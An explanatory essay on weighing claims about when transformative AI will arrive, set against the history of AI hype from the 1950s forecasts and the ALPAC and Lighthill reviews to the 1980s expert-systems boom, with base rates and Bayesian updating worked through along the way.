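# Judging claims about the timing of transformative AI against past technology hype

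## Announcements, forecasts and what each can show

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers have predicted machines of roughly that power since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed without such machines appearing. The newer predictions are for the next few years. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the company could have such a system in-house by the end of 2026, according to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI за крок до загального ШІ* (ZN.ua, 2026). Developers also regularly announce that a system can do something no earlier system could.

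People outside the laboratory have to decide how far to believe these statements, usually without access to the system, and those who make them often gain from being believed. Readers faced the same problem in the 1960s with talk of thinking machines, in the 1980s with expert systems (programs that apply rules drawn from human specialists), and in the 1990s with software that firms had announced but not finished. Those episodes are over, so anyone can now compare the promises with the results.

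### The terms

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Roughly, this is AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages. Or it could itself be the main driver of such a transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be. The definition concerns effects on the world, so a system could qualify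 while lacking many human abilities.

Most people who heard the term "transformative AI" took it to mean something smaller than intended, such as the "fourth industrial revolution" discussed at business conferences. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, tried to correct this by charting six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. In his charts, the change after the first industrial revolution is far larger than anything that followed the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the world wars, or the supposed second and third industrial revolutions. A forecast that AI will create a big new industry is therefore a much weaker claim than a forecast of transformative AI.

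Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but more precise definitions differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions of AGI and related terms. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that do "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it as AI that matches a well-educated adult across ten domains of human cognition. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor, GPT-5, scored 57%.

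The same claim can pass or fail depending on the definition used. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against six positions on what AGI is. The claim passed under a definition based on task performance. It did not pass under definitions based on capability levels, psychometric tests, or how efficiently a system learns new skills. Under an economic definition, the result could not be determined without data on whether AI was replacing workers, and the sixth position rejects yes-or-no verdicts. One author did all the scoring, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are open to dispute. It is harder to dispute the underlying complaint that "better than the average human" does not specify which humans, tasks, or conditions.

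Surveys and older studies use the term human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for AI that can do what human workers can do. The surveys mostly expand HLMI as "high-level machine intelligence", and their definitions differ. An older definition requires machines that carry out most professions at least as well as a typical person. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, uses a stricter one, under which HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The survey, conducted in October 2023, told its 2,778 AI researchers to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

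A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive, and it is most useful as a set of probabilities over years. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Other respondents in the same survey were asked about the "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and they gave it a 50% chance by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the two dates are about 70 years apart, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. The form of the question also affected the HLMI forecasts. The 50% point was 34 years away when respondents were given years and asked for probabilities, but 17 years away when they were given probabilities and asked for years.

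*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a more recent report from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much a single year leaves out. It surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments, in April and May 2026. Under its checkable definition of AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying the 80% by the 50% gives an overall chance of roughly 40%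 by 2050, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" would overstate their view.

### Three kinds of claim

A capability announcement is a developer's public statement that its system can now do something. Because it concerns the present, a test can refute it the same day if somebody outside the company can run the system. A single success makes the claim "can write software" true, however often the system fails, so a refutable claim needs more detail, such as a task length and a success rate. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software tasks by the hours a human expert would need, and reports the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In May 2026, that figure was 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. If other testers found that the model failed half of such tasks, the figure would be wrong. When only the developer can run the system,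 as with the in-house system in Altman's forecast, outsiders have to wait for a release or for an evaluator with access.

A preannouncement is a public statement about a product before anyone can buy it. If it gives a release date, anyone can check on that date whether the product is on sale. The time between the promised date and the delivery is called the slip, and nobody can measure it until the product arrives. On the day of a missed deadline, a product that will come a month late looks just like one that will never come. Vaporware is a product that is announced well before it is finished and then arrives very late or never, so the label is safer to apply in hindsight than at the time. A firm can also meet its date by dropping features, so a fair check needs a record of what the firm promised as well as when.

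Forecasts that a level of AI will arrive by some date are the hardest of the three to check, because checking them requires waiting for the date and defining the level. Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital publishes a yearly *State of AI Report* with predictions for the next twelve months, which he grades a year later. He graded the 2025 edition's ten predictions as two right, five partly right and three wrong, judging each on all its conditions rather than only the easiest. The 2026 edition ends with the prediction "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that this is the only prediction given without a definition, so Benaich has no standard to grade it against.

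"Arrival" is ambiguous too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

Probability forecasts are hard to check against a single event. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the 10% forecast from the 2023 survey will not have failed, since it gave that outcome a 90% chance. Checking probabilities requires many forecasts, to see whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about one time in ten. Nobody has such a track record for AGI because, as Sarma and colleagues observe, it has not arrived. Forecasters can build a record on nearer milestones. The experts in the 2026 panel, for example,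 also predicted METR's longest 80% figure for the end of that year, with a median of 3.4 hours, and they will soon know how they did. But skill at such questions may not carry over to vague questions about events decades away.

Forecasters also change their minds. In December 2025 Hassabis put AGI five to ten years off, in May 2026 he spoke of about 2030, and later that year he moved to 2028 or 2029. Good forecasters should revise on new evidence, but anyone judging their accuracy has to keep a record of each forecast and its original date, because a forecast can't be tested if the forecaster keeps postponing it.

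### Base rates and the comparison class

Before weighing the details of a claim, one needs a starting probability. A base rate, which is how often claims of that kind have come true in the past, can supply it. If a firm has promised ten products and delivered four on time, 40% is a reasonable starting probability that it will deliver the eleventh on time.

The difficulty is deciding which technologies are "of that kind". *Beyond the AI hype*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes sceptics as comparing AI with non-fungible tokens (tradeable digital certificates of ownership), virtual reality and the metaverse, all of which drew great excitement and then fell short. It instead compares AI with steam, electricity and the internet, and argues that AI differs even from these because it contributes to thinking itself and to its own development. Neither list can yield a base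 rate, because the first contains only disappointments and the second only successes. A usable comparison class has to include both, which requires setting the rule for membership before checking how the technologies turned out.

Reference classes can lead to different conclusions even when they are chosen honestly. When critics told Karnofsky in 2016 that AI had a history of false alarms, he granted that researchers had been badly overoptimistic in at least one period, and discounted their views somewhat. He also counted two transitions on the scale of transformative AI in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. Past forecasts help show how far to trust the forecasters, while past transitions help show how surprising such an event would be, though two cases are very few to count from. Karnofsky concluded that there was at least a 10% probability of transformative AI within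 20 years.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, found that about 70% of the predictions in one collection came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a tight-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people who answered one interviewer's questions in 2011 and 2012. People who share assumptions tend to share mistakes, so fifty failed forecasts from one circle may provide little more evidence than one. People still disagree about whether past failures set a base rate for AGI at all.

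### How much a piece of evidence should count

Evidence about the particular claim then moves the starting probability. The likelihood ratio measures how far: it is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 changes nothing. The rule for combining the two, a form of Bayes' theorem, uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

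odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The following numbers are illustrative. A reader gives a claimed capability a 30% chance of being real, which is odds of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. The firm would announce it with probability 0.95 if it were real and 0.6 if it were not. The likelihood ratio of the announcement is 0.95/0.6, or about 1.6, and the chance that the capability is real rises to about 40%. Then an independent group runs a test that a system passes with probability 0.9 if the capability is real and 0.05 if it is not. The system passes. That ratio is 18, and the chance rises to about 92%. The same sum is easier to follow as a count of 10,000 such cases:

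| | Capability real | Capability not real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3,000 | 7,000 | 30% |
| Firm announces it | 2,850 | 4,200 | about 40% |
| System also passes the test | 2,565 | 210 | about 92% |

The announcement changes the reader's estimate so little because the firm would probably have made it anyway. Its value as evidence depends on how often the firm would announce a capability it did not have, not on how impressive it sounds. Motives matter because they affect how often that happens. Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. That does not make his forecast wrong, but it gives him a reason to speak urgently whether or not the date is right. If the firm in this example announced nothing, that would be stronger evidence than the announcement, and the chance would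 fall from 30% to about 5%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the announcement and the test result are independent given the truth, meaning that once we know whether the capability is real, the announcement doesn't help us predict the test result. The assumption fails if firms that announce capabilities they lack have also trained their systems on the test's tasks. If this raised the chance that such a system passes from 0.05 to 0.5, the test's ratio would drop from 18 to 1.8, and the final probability from 92% to about 55%.

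A good test also makes disagreements about the base rate matter less. A more sceptical reader who starts at 10% reaches only 15% after the announcement, but 76% after the original test. No comparable test exists for an AGI forecast before the forecast date, so a reader's conclusion depends far more on the starting probability and the disputed choice of comparison class.

How sure one must be before acting on a claim depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Governments that believe a claim that proves false can spend money on the wrong problem and write rules that burden small firms and stifle useful research. If they dismiss a claim that proves true, dangerous capabilities may arrive before any safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early can entrench measures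 that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

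## The first AI boom and its predictions, 1956–1974

The first AI boom began around 1956, when the field's founders met for a conference at Dartmouth College, and ended in the early 1970s. Muehlhauser traced many of the period's predictions to their original texts. He concluded in 2016 that AI hype had peaked in those years, but also that later writers had exaggerated some of the best-known forecasts. Most of the predicted dates have passed, so readers can check both the forecasts and how people remember them.

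### What the founders predicted

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to operations researchers, who use mathematics to improve decisions in organisations. He had prepared the speech with Allen Newell, and it was published in 1958 as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Simon, Newell and J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in mathematical logic using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that guide a search for an answer without guaranteeing one. Simon and Newell believed that such programs would soon take on the loosely defined problems that executives face.

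Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. He also predicted that critics would accept a computer's music as having considerable aesthetic value, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about such programs. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence he offered. This included the Logic Theorist, a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, another that designed small electric motors, one that played fair checkers, and a computer in Illinois that composed music. Simon warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few".

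IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov, the world's leading chess player, in 1997, though Sullivan (1997) noted in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* that no official title was at stake. Sullivan's closest match for the predicted theorem was the Robbins problem, an algebra question that a program solved in 1996 after it had been open for about 60 years. This met only half of the prediction, because the program found the proof but a person had posed the question. If that result is too minor to count, the next candidates are the famous conjectures that AI systems proved in 2026. The other two predictions are hard to score because Simon did not say which critics would judge the music or how to count psychological theories.

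In an email printed in Rapaport and Simon's *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called all four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That verdict is fair only if a prediction that gets the direction right can miss its date by 30 years and still count as a success.

In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often quote this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980. Muehlhauser points out that the sentence comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide the work. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, meaning that they would do the work in which machines outperformed them least. His examples included operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving, and face-to-face service.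 So he was not predicting mass replacement of workers, and Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level machine intelligence. But people can have a comparative advantage even where machines do every job better, so Simon was still making a claim about what machines would be able to do, and that claim was wrong.

The mathematician I. J. Good gave more explicit dates. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, or roughly 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he chose 1978, at a cost of about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and thought it more likely than not that one would be built before the end of the century. By 1970 his date was 1994, give or take ten years. Because Good published numbers, anyone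 can see that his expected wait grew from 16 years in 1962 to 24 years in 1970, well before his forecast failed.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky of MIT, then 33, said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. The "may" makes this almost impossible to refute. He was more definite in 1967, when he wrote that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years, that forecast failed in 1997.

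The grandest promises were about the Perceptron, a simple neural network that adjusts its connections when it gives a wrong answer. Its inventor, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, demonstrated it for the US Navy in July 1958 on a room-sized IBM 704 computer. After about 50 trials, it could tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. According to The Conversation, the *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected machines that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence. Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond* quotes Rosenblatt himself as saying that it would be possible to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line.

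None of that had a date. The Navy did set a date for a far smaller promise. It planned to finish a first Perceptron machine in about a year for $100,000, according to Visionary Marketing's *Perceptron* (2024). Rosenblatt did build one, the Mark I, which learned to recognise letters of the alphabet. It had 400 light sensors, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. Commercial machines could already read printed characters, so the advance was that the Mark I had learned to do it, as Nagy stresses in *Frank Rosenblatt* (2011). In his own 1958 article, Rosenblatt had set the much harder goal of a system that sees a limited sample of a class of forms and can then recognise any member, such as a man in any posture or costume.

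The table counts the years from each deadline to the event, or to 2026 where the event has not happened.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome | How late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer is chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 | 30 years |
| Computer discovers and proves an important theorem (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | A program solved the Robbins problem in 1996 | 29 years, for the proof alone |
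| Critics value computer music (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | No agreed standard | Unclear |
| Most psychological theories are programs (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Computer models became influential | Unclear |
| Machines can do any work (Simon, 1960) | 1980 | Not yet | At least 46 years |
| Ultraintelligent machine (Good, 1970) | 1984–2004 | Not yet | At least 22 years |
| AI "substantially solved" (Minsky, 1967) | About 1997 | Not by then | Depends on the definition |
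| Perceptrons walk, talk and are conscious (US Navy, 1958) | No date | Not as described | No deadline to miss |

### The *Life* article and the 1972 survey

Perhaps the most quoted prediction of the period is one that Minsky denied making. In a November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, and that it would reach genius level a few months later.

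Minsky objected as soon as he saw the article and wrote a long rebuttal. There are good reasons to distrust Darrach. Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with him for the article, said the team was changing computers throughout the visit and never demonstrated anything, yet Darrach wrote as if he had watched the robot Shakey hurry from office to office. Darrach also claimed the robot could explore the moon by itself for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. He misspelled Shakey's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

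Minsky may still have said it. He later recalled sharing his colleague John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing this view dates from 1981. Still, a disputed quotation in such a careless article is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. The Conversation nevertheless repeats the prediction as fact.

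A 1972 survey is a better guide to opinion in the field. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. Of these, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said later (figures are rounded). The first group had been proved wrong by 1992 and the second by 2022, so only the third could still be right.

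The survey came late in the boom, when many researchers had already been disappointed, and it did not measure how confident respondents were. Muehlhauser knows of no earlier survey. He notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain no forecast at all, and that sceptics may have had less reason than optimists to write one. So a collection of famous predictions may make the whole field look more optimistic than it was.

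### Why the demonstrations misled

The programs behind the optimism worked, but only in very restricted settings. A chess program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Herbert Gelernter's geometry program proved theorems from the opening pages of Euclid. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed a computer translating selected Russian sentences into readable English, such as "TNT is produced from coal." At the end of the period, Terry Winograd's program at MIT could converse in ordinary English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table.

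Many of these programs worked by searching through possible moves or steps. If a program has *b* choices at each step and looks *d* steps ahead, then

number of sequences to consider = *b*^*d*

A program with three choices at each step has to consider 729 sequences to look six steps ahead. With 30 choices, which is closer to a position in chess, it has to consider 729 million. A computer a thousand times as fast would let it look only about two steps further in the 30-choice case. This growth, called the combinatorial explosion, can make a program that does well on a toy problem useless on a real one.

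Programmers could reduce the search with heuristics, as Simon and Newell did. But a good heuristic usually came from a person's detailed knowledge of one subject, and good rules for chess did not help a program translate. Some of the founders had expected whatever solved chess to work for everything else, because they thought great chess playing contained the core of human intellect.

A 1982 *Fortune* article, which Muehlhauser quotes, calls the underlying mistake the "first-step fallacy", the assumption that success on a simple version of a problem is the first step to solving the whole. A small demonstration has a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that a method will scale up, because a method that never will can succeed at the demonstration about as easily.

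Machine translation shows how easy the mistake was to make. According to the translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, workers solved many problems in the first year of research and came to feel that a working system was close. But they had solved the easiest problems, and the few that remained were very hard, so the number solved didn't indicate how much work was left.

### The early critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most substantial criticism at the time. According to Brey (2001), RAND had recruited him to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led there. His report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), described how research on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had in each case begun with dramatic success and then met unexpected difficulty.

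Much of Dreyfus's evidence came from checking claims that others had repeated. Newell, Shaw and Simon had described their unfinished chess program as good in the opening. Encouraged by this, the mathematician Norbert Wiener told an audience of philosophers in 1959 that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. In October 1960, Newell, Shaw and Simon's program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. W. R. Ashby, another leading figure, praised Gelernter's program for a proof about isosceles triangles that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the proof went back to Pappus, in about 300 AD.

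He also checked the one forecast that had already come due. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not doing so. The Logic Theorist had proved 38 of 52 chosen theorems, but a program by Hao Wang proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. That weakened the case that the Logic Theorist's success revealed something about human thinking.

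Dreyfus then tried to explain the stall. He argued that people have a background awareness that guides their attention, can separate the essential from the accidental, and can tolerate ambiguity. Programs for digital computers, in his view, lack all of these abilities. He concluded that major progress in two of his four types of intelligent activity would have to wait for an entirely different kind of computer.

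This part of the argument was much weaker. Seymour Papert of MIT wrote a long rebuttal, reproduced on Daily Papert as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He accused Dreyfus of concluding that no algorithm could work because he could not imagine how one would. Deep Blue's later success at chess supported Papert on that point, since it was a digital computer. Muehlhauser reads Dreyfus more generously, as discussing digital computers programmed with 1960s techniques, and finds him largely correct on that reading.

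Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and had been at Dartmouth, had similar doubts. In 1961 he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components shared a function and no single part had a simple job. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. He still expected remarkable advances in heuristic programming within 10 or 20 years.

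John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, spoke on the same 1961 panel as Shannon and admitted he was no expert on computers. McCarthy told him his picture of the field was almost completely false. Minsky bet that an IBM 704 would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked how long that would take and whether he would live to see it.

### The reviews by ALPAC and Lighthill

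Three years later, Pierce became chairman of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which had to answer such questions for the government. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation had paid for machine translation for about a decade and wanted advice on what to do next. The committee first examined the demand for translators. *Language and Machines* (1966), its report, stated that the government had no shortage of them. About 500 translators were registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator.

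The committee then looked at tests of how well people could use the machines' output. Readers of unedited machine translations in physics were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing narrowed the gaps, but when the Georgetown project tried it in 1962, the edited version took slightly longer to produce and cost more than an ordinary translation. The committee concluded that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect".

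ALPAC also printed recent samples of machine translation beside sentences from the 1954 demonstration, and the older ones were easier to read. One of the newer systems had translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets" in an article on space biology. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls the comparison unfair because the demonstration system handled only a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones translated unprepared text. He is right that the comparison cannot measure ten years of progress, but it does show how little the 1954 demonstration had revealed about translating ordinary text.

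The ALPAC report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for some 20 years, though Hutchins thinks people exaggerate its effect. Projects in Texas and at Wayne State University continued into the 1970s, and Georgetown had lost its funding in 1963, before the committee existed. The report's often repeated figure of $20 million for past spending included conferences, foreign research and probably a good deal of computer equipment. Hutchins estimates that American spending on machine translation research was closer to $12–13 million.

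The committee's advice was also milder than its reputation. It wanted machine translation research to continue "in the name of science", without the promise of practical results, and Pierce proposed $2.5–3 million a year for research on computers and language. Nelson (1967) wrongly wrote in *Science* that the committee did not advocate spending on further machine translation research.

The British review covered the whole of AI. The Science Research Council, which funded university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and several replies. Lighthill found respectable if disappointing work in automation and in computer models of the nervous system. He saw little value in the area between them,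 which included robots and general-purpose problem solvers. Programs succeeded when their authors supplied a lot of human knowledge about a narrow subject. General programs struggled with the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search as problems get larger.

Lighthill used chess as one of his tests. After 25 years of work, the best programs played like experienced amateurs at an English county club, and they owed most of that ability to rules written by people. He admired Winograd's program, but observed that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. Respected scientists were still writing to him about the prospect of an all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines beyond human intelligence by 2000.

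Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, replied that the middle area was basic research with its own clear aim, to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour, and that the other two areas could hardly flourish without it. McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* pointed out that Lighthill listed many researchers but cited no specific papers, which made his judgments hard to check. Lighthill was right that general-purpose intelligence would not arrive in the 20th century, but wrong to describe computer recognition of handwriting as completely out of reach.

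The British academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, and according to one history that Muehlhauser cites, the government ended support for AI at all but two universities. American military funding for AI also fell around this time. Funding for neural network research had nearly vanished earlier, after Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that simple networks had severe limits, although much larger networks of the same general kind underlie today's AI systems.

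Some histories date the first AI winter from about 1973. An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after researchers fail to keep their promises. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson calls 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the prospect of practical applications kept overall funding up.

### What an outsider could have judged

Outsiders could easily check several of the boom's claims without understanding programming. They could ask for the record of a chess program's games, look up the age of a geometry proof, or notice in 1963 that Gelernter's deadline had passed. People who knew the subject of a prediction could often judge it better than people who knew computers. A chess player quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* remembers reading the papers on the RAND chess program and laughing at Simon's forecast, because he "knew too much about chess".

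Scepticism alone was a poor guide, since some sceptics had bad arguments. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, claimed in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about the limits of formal systems ruled out machine intelligence, without explaining why it would not rule out human intelligence too. The mathematician Richard Bellman answered Simon and Newell within four months, in a letter quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). He advised anyone who wanted to be honoured as a prophet never to make negative predictions. He was right to be suspicious, but his joke did not help readers tell which of the four forecasts was weakest.

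ALPAC's critique was the soundest by the standards of the time. It defined the task, compared the machine with the human alternative, and relied on measurements that others could repeat. Dreyfus's account of the stalled programs was nearly as good, and any reader could follow his references. His theory of what digital computers could never do was harder to judge, and an outsider in 1965 had no way to settle his dispute with Papert. Lighthill's readers had to trust his judgment for much of his case, though his remarks on chess and on Winograd's blocks program were specific enough to check.

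Muehlhauser tried to estimate what he would have believed at the time. He thinks that if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours, mostly by talking to optimists like Simon and Minsky, he might well have believed them. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus. He admits he cannot know how persuasive Dreyfus would have seemed to someone who did not already know what happened over the next 50 years.

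Even the best critics could offer guidance only about the near term. Victor Yngve, who led machine translation research at MIT, told ALPAC that the existing systems were useless without human editing. He was also convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but said it was "anybody's guess" when researchers would have the knowledge it required.

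## The expert systems boom, 1980–1993

In his review, Lighthill found that the most successful programs were those built on human knowledge of a narrow subject. Over the next decade, researchers turned this kind of program into a product called the expert system, and large companies began to buy it. According to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. By 1993, the leading maker of specialised AI computers was bankrupt.

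### How an expert system works

An expert system keeps its rules separate from the program that uses them. The rules come from specialists and have the form "if this, then that". The program, called an inference engine, finds a rule whose conditions hold, applies it, and looks again, because each conclusion may meet the conditions of another rule. Here are three invented rules for checking computer orders:

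1. If the order includes a disk drive but no disk controller, add a disk controller.
2. If the order includes a disk controller and the main cabinet is full, add a second cabinet.
3. If the order includes a second cabinet, add a second power supply.

Suppose a customer orders a disk drive and enough other parts to fill the main cabinet. At first only rule 1 applies. Once the engine has added the controller, rule 2 applies, and the new cabinet then triggers rule 3. Through this process, called forward chaining, the engine infers that the order needs an extra power supply, even though no rule mentions both disk drives and power supplies. An engine can also chain backwards, starting from a question such as "does this order need a second power supply?" and looking for rules that would answer it.

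If the manufacturer releases a disk drive with a built-in controller, Rule 1 adds a controller that the customer doesn't need, and the engine then adds a useless cabinet and power supply. The program can't detect the mistake because it contains no information about what a controller is for. Somebody has to find the faulty rule, rewrite it, and check which other rules depended on it.

Some programs reasoned in more depth, but Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described them as usually too slow for large real-world problems. Commercial developers therefore relied on "knowledge engineers", who interviewed specialists, drafted rules, ran them on test cases and went back to the specialists about the errors. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, identifies this work as the main cost of building a system. Customers later discovered, according to Senator, that the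 systems couldn't learn, had no common sense, and became unreliable at the edge of their subject. Even a good system might do only a small part of a professional's job. Doctors, for example, gained little from programs that made diagnoses, because diagnosis takes up little of their working time.

### R1 and the systems that followed

The boom's main success was R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) called XCON. DEC's customers chose from a wide range of computer parts, so some orders included incompatible parts or lacked essential ones. Staff checked the orders by hand, and many attempts to automate this work had failed before John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built R1. DEC received the first version in 1980. By 1986, R1 had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

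The textbook that Muehlhauser quotes estimates that R1 was saving DEC $40 million a year by 1986. Middlesex University and Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* both give $25 million. The estimates may differ because they count different systems, since Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* attributes DEC's figure of more than $40 million to R1 and a related system together.

R1 also took a lot of work to maintain. Polit, writing from inside DEC in *R1 And Beyond*, reported that the company's engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system themselves. R1 had about 750 rules on delivery and 2,500 by 1984. Wright (1993) gives later estimates of as many as 6,000 and reports that 40–50% of R1's product knowledge changed each year. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford, the best-known promoter of expert systems, held that a few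 hundred well-chosen rules could match a skilled professional.

By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems. At an assumed $100,000 each per year, they cost the company about $6 million a year. Even the lower estimate of R1's savings is well above that, so DEC probably did save a lot of money.

R1 was far from typical. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use by about 1988 and another 500 in development, and together they saved an estimated $10 million a year. If the savings came from the 100 in use, each saved about $100,000 a year, or 1/250 of the lower figure for R1's savings. DuPont's head of AI gave Time a higher count of 200 in use and expected 2,000 by 1990. When systems are this small, the count depends heavily on what qualifies as an expert system.

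Working systems were hard to find outside a few large companies. At a 1984 conference, an audience member asked for examples of successful expert systems other than R1, which was "fast becoming ancient history". McDermott named several, but did not know how much their owners used them or what they saved. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) still described the Hubble system as one of very few rule-based expert systems ever to enter operation.

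### Japan's Fifth Generation project and its rivals

Governments promised more than DEC did. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and work began the next year. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

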